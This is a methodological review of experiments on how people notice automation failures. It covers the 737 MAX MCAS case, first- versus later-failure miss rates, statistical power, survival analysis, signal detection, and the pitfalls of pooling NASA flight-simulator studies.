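Whether a failure has a cause affects how easily people can catch it. MCAS, a system on the 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated a steep angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. In two fatal crashes, the sensor was wrong. Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to apply a standard procedure, but the faulty sensor also set off alarms and instrument errors that kept the crews busy. Van Paassen and colleagues note that a person watching the sensor's signal would have seen it indicate a stall during an otherwise normal climb and concluded that the sensor had failed. The pilots' instruments did not show that signal.

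In the Berlin simulation, the tank levels and flow meters stayed correct when the aid was wrong, so a student who read them properly could always find the error. In the 737, the fault that caused the automation's error also damaged the evidence the crew needed. Laboratory miss rates for wrong advice therefore apply best to failures that leave independent evidence intact, and are probably too low for failures like the 737's. An experimenter could test this by letting one faulty sensor feed both the aid and some of the displays. Participants could then also learn to expect errors whenever that sensor behaved oddly.

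Other researchers doubt that automation failure is the right category to start from. Chiou, in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), notes that researchers generally take the term to mean performance below a widely accepted standard or expectation. This leaves unclear whether the system includes people and organisations, and who decides that it has fallen short. She thinks a taxonomy of failures may not directly help prevent them, though it could help testers identify hazards. These questions seem not to arise in an experiment, because the experimenter sets the standard, but they matter when someone applies the miss rate to a workplace where a pilot and a manufacturer disagree about whether the automation failed.

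*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and an accident still follows. An aid's failure is visible when its advice disappears but not when its diagnosis is wrong, so part of the difference between missing and wrong advice comes from what the display shows. Designers might reduce that difference by showing the readings behind each diagnosis.

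Neither set of categories includes miss rates for each kind of failure. Experimenters can use the categories to find failures they have never simulated, but they still have to measure whether people respond differently to different kinds of failure.

### Salience and difficulty

Failure types often differ in how noticeable they are and in how hard the underlying problem is to solve. An experimenter who ignores these differences may attribute their effects to the type itself.

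Failure types can differ in salience, which is how strongly an event draws attention. Clegg and colleagues used a master alarm that turned from green to red at every fault, and participants took their first diagnostic action after about seven seconds for every failure type. The types could therefore differ only in what happened after detection. Without the alarm, some participants would probably not have noticed the fault when the advice was missing, and missing advice might have looked like the more dangerous type. A ranking from a simulation with an alarm does not carry over to one without it. To account for this, the experimenter can announce every fault in the same way, or record detection and diagnosis separately for each type.

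Difficulty is a problem because each failure of an aid comes with a particular fault. In another constructed example, the experimenter pairs missing advice with an easy valve leak and wrong advice with a harder sensor fault:

| Failure type | Fault | Miss rate by hand | Miss rate when the aid fails | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing advice | Valve leak | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Wrong advice | Sensor fault | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

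Wrong advice again appears 25 points worse than missing advice, but the whole gap comes from the faults, because each type of failure adds 20 points to the miss rate that people would have had by hand. The simplest remedy is to use the same fault for both types. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can give half of each group the valve leak and the other half the sensor fault. This design needs a manual group for each fault.

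Wrong recommendations also vary in how plausible they are. A diagnosis that fits the most obvious symptom is easier to believe than one that the nearest gauge contradicts. If everyone in an experiment sees the same wrong diagnosis, the miss rate may apply only to that diagnosis, and half as many people might have missed a different one. Randomly assigning each participant one of four or five wrong diagnoses makes the result more general, and it requires few extra participants if the experimenter only wants the average miss rate.

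### Counterbalancing and what it assumes

Researchers usually separate order from type within participants by counterbalancing. Half of the participants get wrong advice first and missing advice later, and the other half get the reverse order. With the constructed rates from the first table, the gaps in the two halves are 0.40 and −0.10. Their average, 0.15, is the first-failure effect. Half the difference between them, 0.25, is the effect of type.

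This works if experiencing one failure changes the response to a later one by the same amount, whatever the types of the two failures. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Suppose a failure lowers the miss rate by 15 points for later failures of the same type and doesn't change it for the other type. Participants who meet wrong advice first miss 55% of first failures and 30% of later ones, and the others miss 30% and then 55%. The gaps are 25 and −25 points, which average to zero. The experimenter would report that being first makes no difference, although the miss rate for each type would fall by 15 points if participants met that type again.

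A test for an interaction, meaning a first-failure effect that is larger for one type than for the other, does not reliably detect this. In a counterbalanced experiment with two orders, that test only compares the total number of misses in the two halves of the sample. Here the totals are 0.55 + 0.30 and 0.30 + 0.55 misses per person, which are equal, so there is no interaction to detect. Even if the totals had differed, it could have been because one type teaches people more than the other.

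To find out, the experimenter has to include people who meet the same type twice. As in the Berlin design, everyone should also meet the critical failure at the same point in the session, whether or not they have met an earlier one:

| Earlier failure | Critical failure is missing advice | Critical failure is wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | First failure | First failure |
| Missing advice | Later failure, same type | Later failure, new type |
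| Wrong advice | Later failure, new type | Later failure, same type |

The top row repeats Wickens and colleagues' comparison. Comparing the top cell in each column with the cell where the earlier failure was of the same type gives the first-failure effect for that type. The cells for a new type show whether experience with one type of failure carries over to another. Participants must notice the earlier failure. The design needs 120 people in six groups of 20, and groups of that size can detect only very large differences.

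### The cost of detecting an interaction

Finding out whether the first-failure effect depends on type is much more expensive than measuring either effect alone. Suppose N people are divided equally among four groups (first or later failure, missing or wrong advice), each person gives one response, and σ² is the variance of one response. To estimate the effect of order, the experimenter compares half of the sample with the other half:

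variance of the order effect = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

The interaction is a difference in differences, so its estimate uses four separate miss rates, each from a quarter of the sample:

variance of the interaction = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The variance is four times as large, so the standard error is twice as large. An interaction as large as the order effect therefore takes about four times as many participants to detect with the same power. One that is half as large takes four times as many again, or sixteen times. With the variances from the constructed table, the totals for 80% power are:

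| Effect to detect | Size | Total participants |
|---|---|---|
| Type, averaged over order | 0.25 | 104 |
| Order, averaged over type | 0.15 | 288 |
| Interaction as large as the order effect | 0.15 | about 1,150 |
| Interaction half as large | 0.075 | about 4,600 |

An interaction of 0.15 would mean, for example, that being first adds 22.5 points to the miss rate for wrong advice and 7.5 points for missing advice. This difference is large in practice, because training against one type would then help three times as much as training against the other. But an experiment with 288 people, which has 80% power to detect the order effect, has only about 29% power to detect this interaction and about 10% power to detect one half as large.

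A null result from such an experiment therefore does not show that the first-failure effect is the same for both types. With 288 people, the 95% interval for the interaction extends about 21 points on either side of the estimate, which leaves a wide range of possible differences between the types.

A laboratory that can recruit only about 100 people is better off answering one question. Comparing wrong with missing advice at the first failure takes 61 people per group, or 122 in all, assuming miss rates of 0.55 and 0.30, and a manual group would add to that total. Comparing first with later failures for missing advice alone takes 121 per group, assuming miss rates of 0.30 and 0.15. The laboratory should report the failure type with either result, because a first-failure effect for missing advice may not generalize to wrong advice.

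## Scoring and analysing one response per person

The miss rate depends on how long participants are given to respond as well as on the participants themselves.

### How long a response still counts

The miss criterion is the longest time after the start of a failure at which a response still counts as a detection. Given enough time, almost everyone notices the failure. Wickens and colleagues had meant to add accident reports to their pooled simulator data, but in nearly all of the most relevant accidents the pilots had eventually detected the event, so a miss rate would have been of little use.

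The most defensible limits are based on the consequences of the failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies steering failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. In the air traffic task that Griffiths and colleagues used, an alarm sounds when two aircraft come too close, and a controller who acts after the alarm is too late.

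If the task doesn't set a time limit, the experimenter has to choose one, and the choice can be arbitrary. Wickens and colleagues tested a computer model of noticing, called N-SEEV, in which a simulated eye moves around the cockpit twice a second. It goes more often to places that stand out, matter to the pilot or are likely to change. The model gives the time until the eye lands on the unexpected event, and the researchers counted the event as missed if that took more than 7.5 seconds. They admit they had "no firm basis" for this limit, except that it gave the best fit to earlier data on pilots noticing display changes and the best correlation with the pooled miss rates. Because they chose the limit partly for that correlation, the model's agreement with the pooled miss rates (r = 0.73) is weaker evidence than it looks.

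The 7.5-second limit does not transfer to other tasks either. Clegg and colleagues' participants took about seven seconds to start diagnosing a fault that a red alarm had announced, so with that limit, many attentive people might have counted as misses.

### Response times when some people never respond

Suppose two groups of ten people each meet one failure and have 60 seconds to report it (a constructed example). In the automation group, three people detect it, after 12, 15 and 18 seconds, and seven miss it. In the manual group, six people detect it, after 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 45 seconds, and four miss it. The comparison depends on the miss criterion:

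| Time limit | Misses with automation | Misses under manual control |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 seconds | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 18 seconds | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 30 seconds | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 60 seconds | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Response times can also mislead if the experimenter averages only the people who responded. The detectors took 15 seconds on average with automation and 28 seconds under manual control, but these averages leave out seven people with automation and only four under manual control, all of whom had taken more than 60 seconds. Griffiths and colleagues also scored response times only for the conflicts that participants resolved, so their finding that people with the more automated tool were 12.1 seconds slower does not include the failures that nobody dealt with.

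One remedy is to count each miss as 60 seconds. The automation group then averages (12 + 15 + 18 + 7 × 60) / 10 = 46.5 seconds and the manual group 41 seconds, so the automation group is now slower. Medical statisticians call this average the restricted mean survival time. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the mean of the time to the event or a chosen limit, whichever is smaller. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. Here the curve shows the proportion of people who have not yet detected the failure at each moment.

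Researchers developed survival analysis for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. The time of death of those patients is right-censored, meaning that the researchers know only that it is later than the last observation. A missed failure is the same kind of datum. Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, recommend these methods to psychologists because dropping trials without a response can make the average response time too low. They describe the data by the hazard, which is the probability that a response comes in a given interval if it has not come before. In the constructed example:

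| Seconds after the failure | Automation: detections among those who had not yet responded | Manual control: the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 3 of 10 (0.30) | 2 of 10 (0.20) |
| 20 to 40 | 0 of 7 (0) | 3 of 8 (0.38) |
| 40 to 60 | 0 of 7 (0) | 1 of 5 (0.20) |

With automation, people noticed the failure in the first 20 seconds or not at all, while some people in the manual group noticed it later. An alert after 20 seconds would therefore help the automation group most. The table can't show why the hazard fell to zero. People may have looked elsewhere after the first moments, or the three watchful people may have responded early, leaving seven who would never have looked. A single yes-or-no response has the same ambiguity between chance and stable differences.

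Clinical trials usually summarise such data by a hazard ratio, the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other. Royston and Parmar argue that a single number misleads if the hazard ratio changes over time, as when surgery kills some patients early but helps the survivors later. In the example, the hazard ratio of automation to manual control is 1.5 in the first interval and zero afterwards, so an average of the two would not describe either period.

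The restricted mean avoids this problem but depends on the limit. With a limit of 30 seconds, it is 25.5 seconds for the automation group and 26.5 for the manual group, so the automation group is faster again. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* warns that the difference can change sign if the survival curves cross, as they do here between 25 and 30 seconds. The experimenter therefore has to fix the limit before seeing the data, and should publish every response time so that others can apply other limits. Wickens and colleagues could not analyse response times because very few of the studies they pooled had reported them.

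Response times do not always add power. The difference of 5.5 seconds in the example has a standard error of about 9. By Royston and Parmar's sample size formula, the experimenter would need about 216 people per group to detect it reliably, compared with 42 per group to detect the difference between miss rates of 70% and 40%. The automation group's faster detections cancel part of the effect of its extra misses. The usual test, which *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* describes, also assumes that the estimated means follow a normal distribution. With ten people per group and most values at 60 seconds, it is safer to reshuffle participants between the groups many times and count how often a difference at least as large appears.

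*Effects of driver compensatory behaviour on risks of critical pedestrian collisions* applied survival analysis to braking. Drivers braked at every event in the baseline condition, but in the two other conditions they did not brake at an estimated 2% and 13% of events. Each driver met several events, which an ordinary test of survival curves treats as independent.

A fixed time limit causes no bias, because it stops everyone at the same moment regardless of their behaviour. Other endings can cause bias, for example when a trial stops because a student sends the wrong repair order after 20 seconds. Treating that student as someone who might still have found the fault is reasonable only if the student resembles those who were still checking at 20 seconds, which is unlikely. Panis and colleagues make the same point about wrong key presses and advise analysing response time and accuracy together.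 In a first-failure experiment, the simplest solution is to count a wrong repair as a miss.

### Tests for a handful of misses

The Berlin sessions with 5 correct diagnoses produced 6 misses among 22 first failures and none among 22 later ones. Small studies often have an empty cell like this, and the standard methods treat it differently:

| Method | Result for 6 of 22 against 0 of 22 |
|---|---|
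| Fisher's exact test | p = 0.021 |
| Unconditional exact test | p ≈ 0.01 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | No finite estimate |
| Penalised logistic regression | Odds of a miss about 18 times as high (rough 95% interval 0.9 to 340) |
| Bayesian beta-binomial model | 25 points more misses (95% interval about 6 to 45) |

Fisher's test takes the total of 6 misses as given and calculates how often chance alone would put them all in one group. But the experimenters fixed only the group sizes, and the total could have been different. An unconditional test allows for every possible total. It calculates the probability of a difference at least this extreme for each miss rate that the groups might share, and reports the largest of these probabilities. With small groups, it usually has more power than Fisher's test, whose p-values tend to be too large. The unconditional test is the better choice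 if the experimenter has nothing to adjust for.

Logistic regression can adjust for other variables, such as how well each person did in manual practice. However, it compares groups by the ratio of their odds, and if one group has no misses, its odds of a miss are zero and the estimated ratio is infinite. Software often prints an enormous coefficient with an even larger standard error, which a hurried reader may mistake for no effect. Penalised regression gives a finite estimate. With two groups and no other variables, the common version, Firth's, is equivalent to adding half a person to each of the four cells of the table. The interval is very wide because data with an empty cell contain little information about the size of the ratio.

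A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes the researcher's beliefs about each miss rate before seeing the data. A flat prior, under which every miss rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, has the same effect as adding one miss and one detection to each group. With this prior, the estimated miss rates for the Berlin groups are 7/24 and 1/24. The probability that people miss first failures more often is 99.5%, and the probability that the gap exceeds 10 percentage points is over 90%. An airline can use such a probability to decide whether a drill is worth the cost. The flat prior makes little difference with groups of 22, but with eight pilots it supplies a fifth of the information, so researchers should report how the answer changes under other priors.

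All these results overstate the first-failure effect, because the longer Berlin sessions showed almost no difference, and no statistical test can correct for choosing a comparison after seeing which one looks best.

### First and later failures in the same people

If each participant meets two failures, the two responses come from the same person, and tests for separate groups do not apply. McNemar's test uses only the people whose two responses differ. In the hypothetical experiment described earlier, 20 of 40 participants missed the first failure and 12 missed the second:

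| | Missed the second | Detected the second |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first | 10 | 10 |
| Detected the first | 2 | 18 |

Ten people missed only the first failure and two missed only the second. If order made no difference, each of these 12 people would be equally likely to have missed the first or the second, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would have probability 0.039. Fisher's test gives about 0.11 because it treats the two sets of responses as separate groups of 40 and ignores how much the same person's responses resemble each other.

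McNemar's test cannot show whether experience of a failure, practice or the failure type made the second failure easier to notice. The experimenter also cannot apply the test only to participants who noticed the first failure, because their miss rate at that failure is zero by selection and can only stay the same or rise at the second. That restriction is sensible when counting later failures.

### When the difference is not significant

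Griffiths and colleagues compared how many missed conflicts people resolved with the more and the less automated tool. They obtained p = 0.14 and wrote that there was no difference. But this p-value means only that, if there were no true difference, 14% of experiments would produce a gap at least as large as theirs. A real difference could still exist that an experiment with 204 participants could not establish.

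To show that two miss rates are practically the same, the experimenter has to say in advance how large a difference would matter. If this margin is 10 percentage points, an equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one of the null hypothesis that the true difference is +10 points or more and one of the null hypothesis that it is −10 points or less. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, the experimenter concludes that the difference lies within the margin. This happens exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10 points.

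In a hypothetical example, two groups count as equivalent if their miss rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. If 3 of 20 people in each group miss the failure, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval runs from about −19 to +19 points, so the result doesn't show equivalence. If 30 of 200 people miss it in one group and 32 of 200 in the other, the interval runs from −5 to +7 points, which does show equivalence. If both true miss rates are 30%, a study needs about 360 people per group for 80% power to show equivalence within 10 points.

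The Berlin comparison found 3 misses in 22 after the long run and 6 in 22 after the short one. The 90% interval for the difference (long minus short) runs from about −33 to +7 points. This is evidence against a rise of 10 points or more in this session, although practice may have hidden one. Run length may still matter, because a fall of 30 points remains possible.

A Bayes factor, which is another way to weigh evidence for no effect, is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* compared false-alarm rates in a simulated search for undersea threats with and without an automatic aid. Before participants were tired, the rates were 82.1% and 80.2%, and the Bayes factor was 5.14 in favour of no difference. This is moderate evidence, but the interval for the effect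 still included differences of up to about a third of a standard deviation in either direction.

With flat priors on the miss rates, the Bayes factor for the Berlin run lengths is 1.9 in favour of no difference, which is weak evidence. Someone who had thought a difference and no difference equally likely would now give no difference a probability of about 66%. Under a prior concentrated on small differences, the factor would be nearer to 1, because small differences and no difference predict almost the same data.

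### Failing to see and declining to report

A participant may say nothing because they noticed nothing wrong, or because they noticed something odd but didn't think it worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (how well people tell a failure from normal operation) from criterion (how much evidence they need before they report a failure). Estimating the two separately normally takes many trials from one person, some with a signal and some without.

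Researchers on inattentional blindness, in which people overlook a visible but unexpected object while busy with something else, face the same restriction as researchers on first failures, because each participant can be surprised only once. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by testing over 25,000 people online, with one critical trial each. In the fifth experiment, participants counted how often white squares bounced off the sides of a display. For three quarters of them, an orange or green shape then crossed the screen for five seconds, while the rest saw nothing extra. All were asked whether they had noticed something new. Among those shown the shape, 71% said yes, compared with 7.2% of the rest.

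Nartker and colleagues treat all these answers as if one "super subject" had given them. With H as the proportion of yes answers when the shape was there, FA as the proportion when it was not, and z as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) = 0.55 + 1.45 ≈ 2.0

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)] ≈ 0.45

A positive c means people were reluctant to say yes. Nartker and colleagues add 0.5 to each cell before calculating, because a false-alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite.

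In a first-failure experiment, the equivalent is a group whose automation never fails. These participants work for as long as the others, and the experimenter asks them the same question at the same point. In a constructed example with 50 people in each cell:

| | Reported a failure when there was one | Reported a failure when there was none | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 25 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 1.9 | 0.94 |
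| Manual control | 35 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 2.0 | 0.49 |

The miss rates are 50% with automation and 30% without. The two groups are almost equally sensitive, and the people with automation miss more failures mainly because they need more evidence before they report one. Encouraging them to report doubts might therefore help more than a clearer display. Being certain of this would take many more participants. With 200, half of whom never meet a failure, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ still extends about 1.0 on either side.

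Nominal trials are an easier source of a false-alarm rate, since participants sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. Griffiths and colleagues found that people with the less automated tool resolved missed conflicts sooner and also intervened more often between aircraft that would have passed safely. Some of their speed may therefore have come from a greater readiness to act, although the tool also highlighted these harmless pairs, which probably prompted the extra interventions. A false-alarm rate measured early in the session may no longer apply when the failure occurs if people become more reluctant to intervene as the automation keeps working.

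The super subject combines responses from many people, who surely differ in how much evidence they need before reporting a shape. Nartker and colleagues expect this variation to make sensitivity look lower than it is. They also assumed that the evidence varies by the same amount whether or not the shape is present. When they relaxed this assumption, d′ stayed between about 1.9 and 2.1. The result describes the group and cannot show which individuals failed to see the shape.

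A forced-choice question does not depend on a person's criterion for reporting that they noticed something. In the first experiment by Nartker and colleagues, an unexpected red line appeared while people judged the arms of a cross, and 28.6% denied noticing anything. When asked to guess whether the line had been on the left or right, 63.6% of these people answered correctly, compared with 50% by chance. An experimenter could also ask participants who reported nothing which of two displays had shown the fault. Above-chance guesses would suggest that people take in information from the display but do not act on it. The failure should still be scored the same way, because a pilot who could have guessed correctly still did nothing. A journal reviewer called the paper's conclusion "modest but important" and linked it to weak methods of collecting reports after the event.

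### Measurements taken before the failure

Each participant gives one response to the failure but many before it. An experimenter can record throughout the reliable run where people look, how often they open a reading and how they rate their trust. An average over dozens of checks is much more precise than one yes-or-no response, so a sample far too small for comparing miss rates can still give an informative comparison of checking rates.

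These measures can also make the comparison of miss rates more precise, if they are taken before the aid is introduced. In the first Berlin experiment, everyone worked by hand for 40 minutes before three of the groups received an aid. Adjusting for accuracy in that block would remove some of the differences between people without removing any of the aid's effect. Adjusting for how often people checked the aid's diagnoses would be a mistake, because the aid may raise the miss rate by making people check less, and the adjustment would then remove that part of its effect.

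Survival analysis can include measures that change from second to second, such as gaze location and heart rate, which Panis and colleagues give as examples. The experimenter divides the time after the failure into short intervals and models the hazard in each one with logistic regression, using whether the person was looking at the failed display as a predictor. This shows whether automation delays people's first look at the display or whether they look but do not react.

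The distinction matters because people can look at the evidence and still miss the failure, as the Berlin logs showed. Wickens and colleagues tested a model that counts an event as noticed once the eye lands on it. The model predicted a smaller difference between first and later events than they found in the pooled data. They suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, so that expectancy changes more than the model allows. They also note that pilots in many of the first-event studies flew with a display that draws the eyes into the cockpit, which would inflate the difference in the data.

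Self-reports are even less dependable substitutes. Griffiths and colleagues compared the last two ratings of workload, fatigue and trust before each failure with the participant's own average. For each point of workload above that average (on a ten-point scale), people were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the missed conflict. For fatigue, the figure was 1.40. Higher trust made them 1.36 times more likely to resolve it, although complacency would be expected to have the opposite effect.

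An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, also with 102 people using the more automated tool, had found that rising trust slowed people down and that workload made no difference. The later experiment replicated neither result. If the link between trust and detection can change direction between two such similar experiments, researchers cannot use a fall in trust as a proxy for a fall in misses. Griffiths and colleagues could examine such changes within a person only because each participant met six failures.

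A measure can replace the outcome only if it captures everything through which the treatment works. In Bahner and colleagues' study, the training led students to check more readings in quiet periods but did not protect them against a wrong diagnosis. Judging the training only by those checks would have led to the conclusion that it worked for both kinds of failure.

### Thresholds from people who report many times

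Sometimes automation loses reliability gradually or slightly, so the failure has no sudden start. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, asked how large such a loss has to be before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people each completed 12 scenarios, inspecting smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In training, the aid was right 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a button when they judged that it had declined.

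For each scenario, Tan and colleagues recorded whether the person had pressed the button by trial 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They fitted a logistic curve that links the size of the loss to the probability of a report, and defined the threshold as the loss at which this probability reaches 50%:

| Trials so far | Threshold, 75% reliable at first | Threshold, 90% reliable at first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
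| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The thresholds at 20 trials are extrapolations, because no participant experienced a loss of more than 10 points. By the end, people whose aid had started at 90% needed a larger loss before they reported it (interval for the difference: 1.1 to 3.2 points). Tan and colleagues think these people expected more strongly that the aid would work, and so dismissed early errors as chance.

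The 75% group's threshold is lower partly because these participants pressed the button more readily, so it does not mean that they detected declines better. According to the fitted curves, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a decline by trial 100 when the aid had started at 75% and nothing had changed, against 9% when it had started at 90%. The curve was also steeper at 90%, so that group distinguished a real loss from none more sharply. Nartker and colleagues' method isolates the difference in criterion, which here is the difference in readiness to press.

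The reanalysis turned 720 scenarios into 3,600 observations by scoring each one at five points, so someone who reported by trial 20 also counts as having reported at the four later points. The model accounts for differences between people but not for this overlap within a scenario, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. Modelling the hazard (the chance of a first report among people who have not yet reported) in each block of 20 trials would count each first report once.

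The experiment also does not measure the response to a first failure. Participants knew they had to look for a decline, and eight of the 12 scenarios contained one, so by the third or fourth scenario they had good reason to expect it. The aid also made errors in training, a quarter of the time in the 75% condition, so by the definition used for first-failure experiments, participants had already experienced their first failure before the measurement began. The thresholds show how well forewarned, practised people detect a decline. Surprised operators would probably need a larger decline or more time.

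To estimate a threshold for first failures, an experimenter would have to give each participant one failure, assign the sizes at random, and fit the curve across people. The curve gives the loss at which half the group notices, but it cannot show whether each participant has a sharp threshold. Tan and colleagues could estimate how much their participants differed only because each had answered 12 times. By their model, someone one standard deviation above average had nearly seven times the odds of reporting.

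## Combining first-failure data across studies: the flight-simulator estimate

A simulator study with eight pilots can't measure a miss rate precisely, but two dozen such studies together contain hundreds of responses. In a NASA-funded project, researchers at San José State University and the contractor Alion Science and Technology pooled the responses to get miss rates for computer models of pilots. NASA could use these models to judge planned cockpit displays and procedures early. The fullest account is *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010). Hooey and Wickens, each with colleagues, had published parts of the work a year earlier.

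### Which studies they pooled

The researchers searched ten journals, conference series and databases, found over 80 studies with off-nominal events, and kept 34. In those 34, pilots flew a simulator with no training about the event and no hint that it might happen. Each pilot met the event once or very rarely. The event had a clear onset, such as a warning light or an aircraft on the runway, and required a measurable response. These rules exclude emergencies that develop slowly or give conflicting signs, as the 737 MAX failures did.

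Of the 34 studies, 26 reported usable miss rates. Wickens and colleagues used the 25 they could sort by phase of flight, location of the event, cockpit displays and expectancy.

Only some of the events were automation failures. More often, another aircraft or a radio tower was in the pilot's path, or a severe weather alert appeared on the instrument panel. A few studies concerned automation, including Beringer and Harris (1999) on autopilot malfunctions and Mosier and colleagues (1998) on automation bias. But when Gore and colleagues set up their attention model, they assumed that most of the data came from small aircraft without automated flight management. The pooled rates therefore measure how pilots respond to surprise in general, and are only indirect evidence of how they respond when automation fails.

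The researchers had also planned to include air traffic controllers' responses to conflict alerts at five control centres. They dropped these data because nearly all the controllers who did not respond had probably noticed the alert and judged it false.

### Summing the counts

Gore and colleagues explain their method with an example in which pilots missed 1 of 5 events in one study and 30 of 50 in another. The pooled result is 31 of 55, or 56%, which is close to the larger study's 60%. A plain average of the two rates would be 40%.

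The researchers compared first events with later ones by applying a chi-square test to the summed counts. Pilots missed 275 of the 820 events that the researchers could classify as first or later, which is 33.5%. If order made no difference, pilots would have missed about 65 of the 195 first events, but they missed 94. The test squares each gap between observed and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds the results. The sum is 24.70, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 0.05 level.

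| Where the event appeared | First event missed | Later events missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 94 of 195 (0.48) | 181 of 625 (0.29) | 0.19 |
| Outside the window | 80 of 161 (0.50) | 92 of 406 (0.23) | 0.27 |
| Inside the cockpit | 14 of 34 (0.41) | 89 of 219 (0.41) | less than 0.01 |

The researchers report an overall miss rate of 0.32, although every event was clearly visible to a pilot who looked in the right place. This rate matches the 298 misses among the 938 events they sorted by location. It can't include all the data from four studies in which pilots had to notice an error in a controller's clearance, such as an instruction to climb to an altitude below their own. Pilots missed 289 of the 446 errors in those studies, or 65%. If the two sets don't overlap, combining them would raise the overall miss rate to about 0.42. An overall rate therefore depends heavily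 on which events the experimenters chose.

### How summing can create an effect

Summing counts treats all the pilots as if they had taken part in one large experiment. In a constructed example, study A uses an event that is hard to see and study B one that is easy to see:

| | First events missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Study A | 24 of 40 (0.60) | 6 of 10 (0.60) |
| Study B | 2 of 10 (0.20) | 8 of 40 (0.20) |
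| Both together | 26 of 50 (0.52) | 14 of 50 (0.28) |

Pilots did not miss first events more often than later ones in either study, but the pooled miss rates differ by 24 points (chi-square = 6.0, p = 0.014). The gap arises because pilots missed 60% of events in study A and 20% in study B, and study A supplied 80% of the first events but only 20% of the later ones. The pooled miss rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.52 for first events and 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.28 for later ones.

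Statisticians call this problem Simpson's paradox. *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, which compares methods for combining very few studies, calls summing the results of all the studies into one table the "collapsed table" method. This method assumes that the underlying risk is the same in every study, which is rarely true.

In medicine, pooling often does limited damage. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, screened 157 meta-analyses and found nine in which pooling reversed the direction of the effect, though never significantly. Reversals are associated with unequal group sizes, and most randomised trials have groups of similar size. The flight-simulator data are far less balanced, with 195 first events and 625 later ones. Most of the 25 studies that Wickens and colleagues list contributed only first events,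 only later events, or neither, so the comparison is largely between different studies, with different simulators, events and pilots.

### The highway-in-the-sky display

The studies differed in at least one way that strongly affects misses, the use of a highway-in-the-sky display. This display draws the planned flight path in perspective, as a tunnel or road that the pilot follows on a screen. In the ten studies used to assess it, the screen was inside the cockpit and kept pilots' eyes away from the window. Pilots flying with the display missed 55% of first events outside the window, while pilots flying without it missed 33%.

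Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the studies of first events used this display more often than the studies of later events did, which probably raised the 0.50 miss rate for first events outside the window. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues had written in a 2009 conference paper on the same project, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, that they took care to avoid major confounds of this kind.

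None of the three 2009 papers estimates how much the display matters, but the counts that Gore and colleagues published make a rough estimate possible. Subtracting the first events from all the events outside the window leaves the later events, plus some whose order the original studies did not report:

| Events outside the window | First events missed | Other events missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
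| With the highway display | 50 of 91 (0.55) | 22 of 68 (0.32) | 0.23 |
| Without it | 19 of 58 (0.33) | 92 of 436 (0.21) | 0.12 |
| All | 69 of 149 (0.46) | 114 of 504 (0.23) | 0.24 |

Pilots had the display in 61% of the first events and 13% of the others. The difference between first events and the others was 0.23 with the display and 0.12 without it. The weighted average of these is about 0.16, so the display accounts for roughly a third of the 0.24 gap. Some of the events with no reported order may have been first events, which would make 0.16 too low. But the studies may also differ in other ways that make it too high.

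The results for head-up displays, which project flight information onto a transparent panel in front of the window, are also consistent with this. Almost none of the pilots who used one also had a highway display. Pilots with a head-up display missed 19 of 51 first events (0.37) and 47 of 118 later ones (0.40), so there is no sign of a first-event effect. But with only 51 first events, a true effect of 10 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

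### Why first events in the cockpit were no harder

Hooey and colleagues attribute the equal miss rates inside the cockpit to what pilots have learned to expect from their work. Warnings and faults on the instrument panel are more common in real flying than obstacles outside, so the first one in a simulator surprises pilots less. This explanation is plausible, and an experimenter could test it by giving the same panel faults to pilots and to people who have never flown. If it is right, only the novices should miss the first fault more often than later ones.

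In the journal article, Wickens and colleagues are less sure. They call the result "somewhat surprising" and suspect that other differences between the studies cancelled out a real effect. The highway display is unlikely to fully explain the result, because it draws pilots' eyes into the cockpit and might even help them notice events there.

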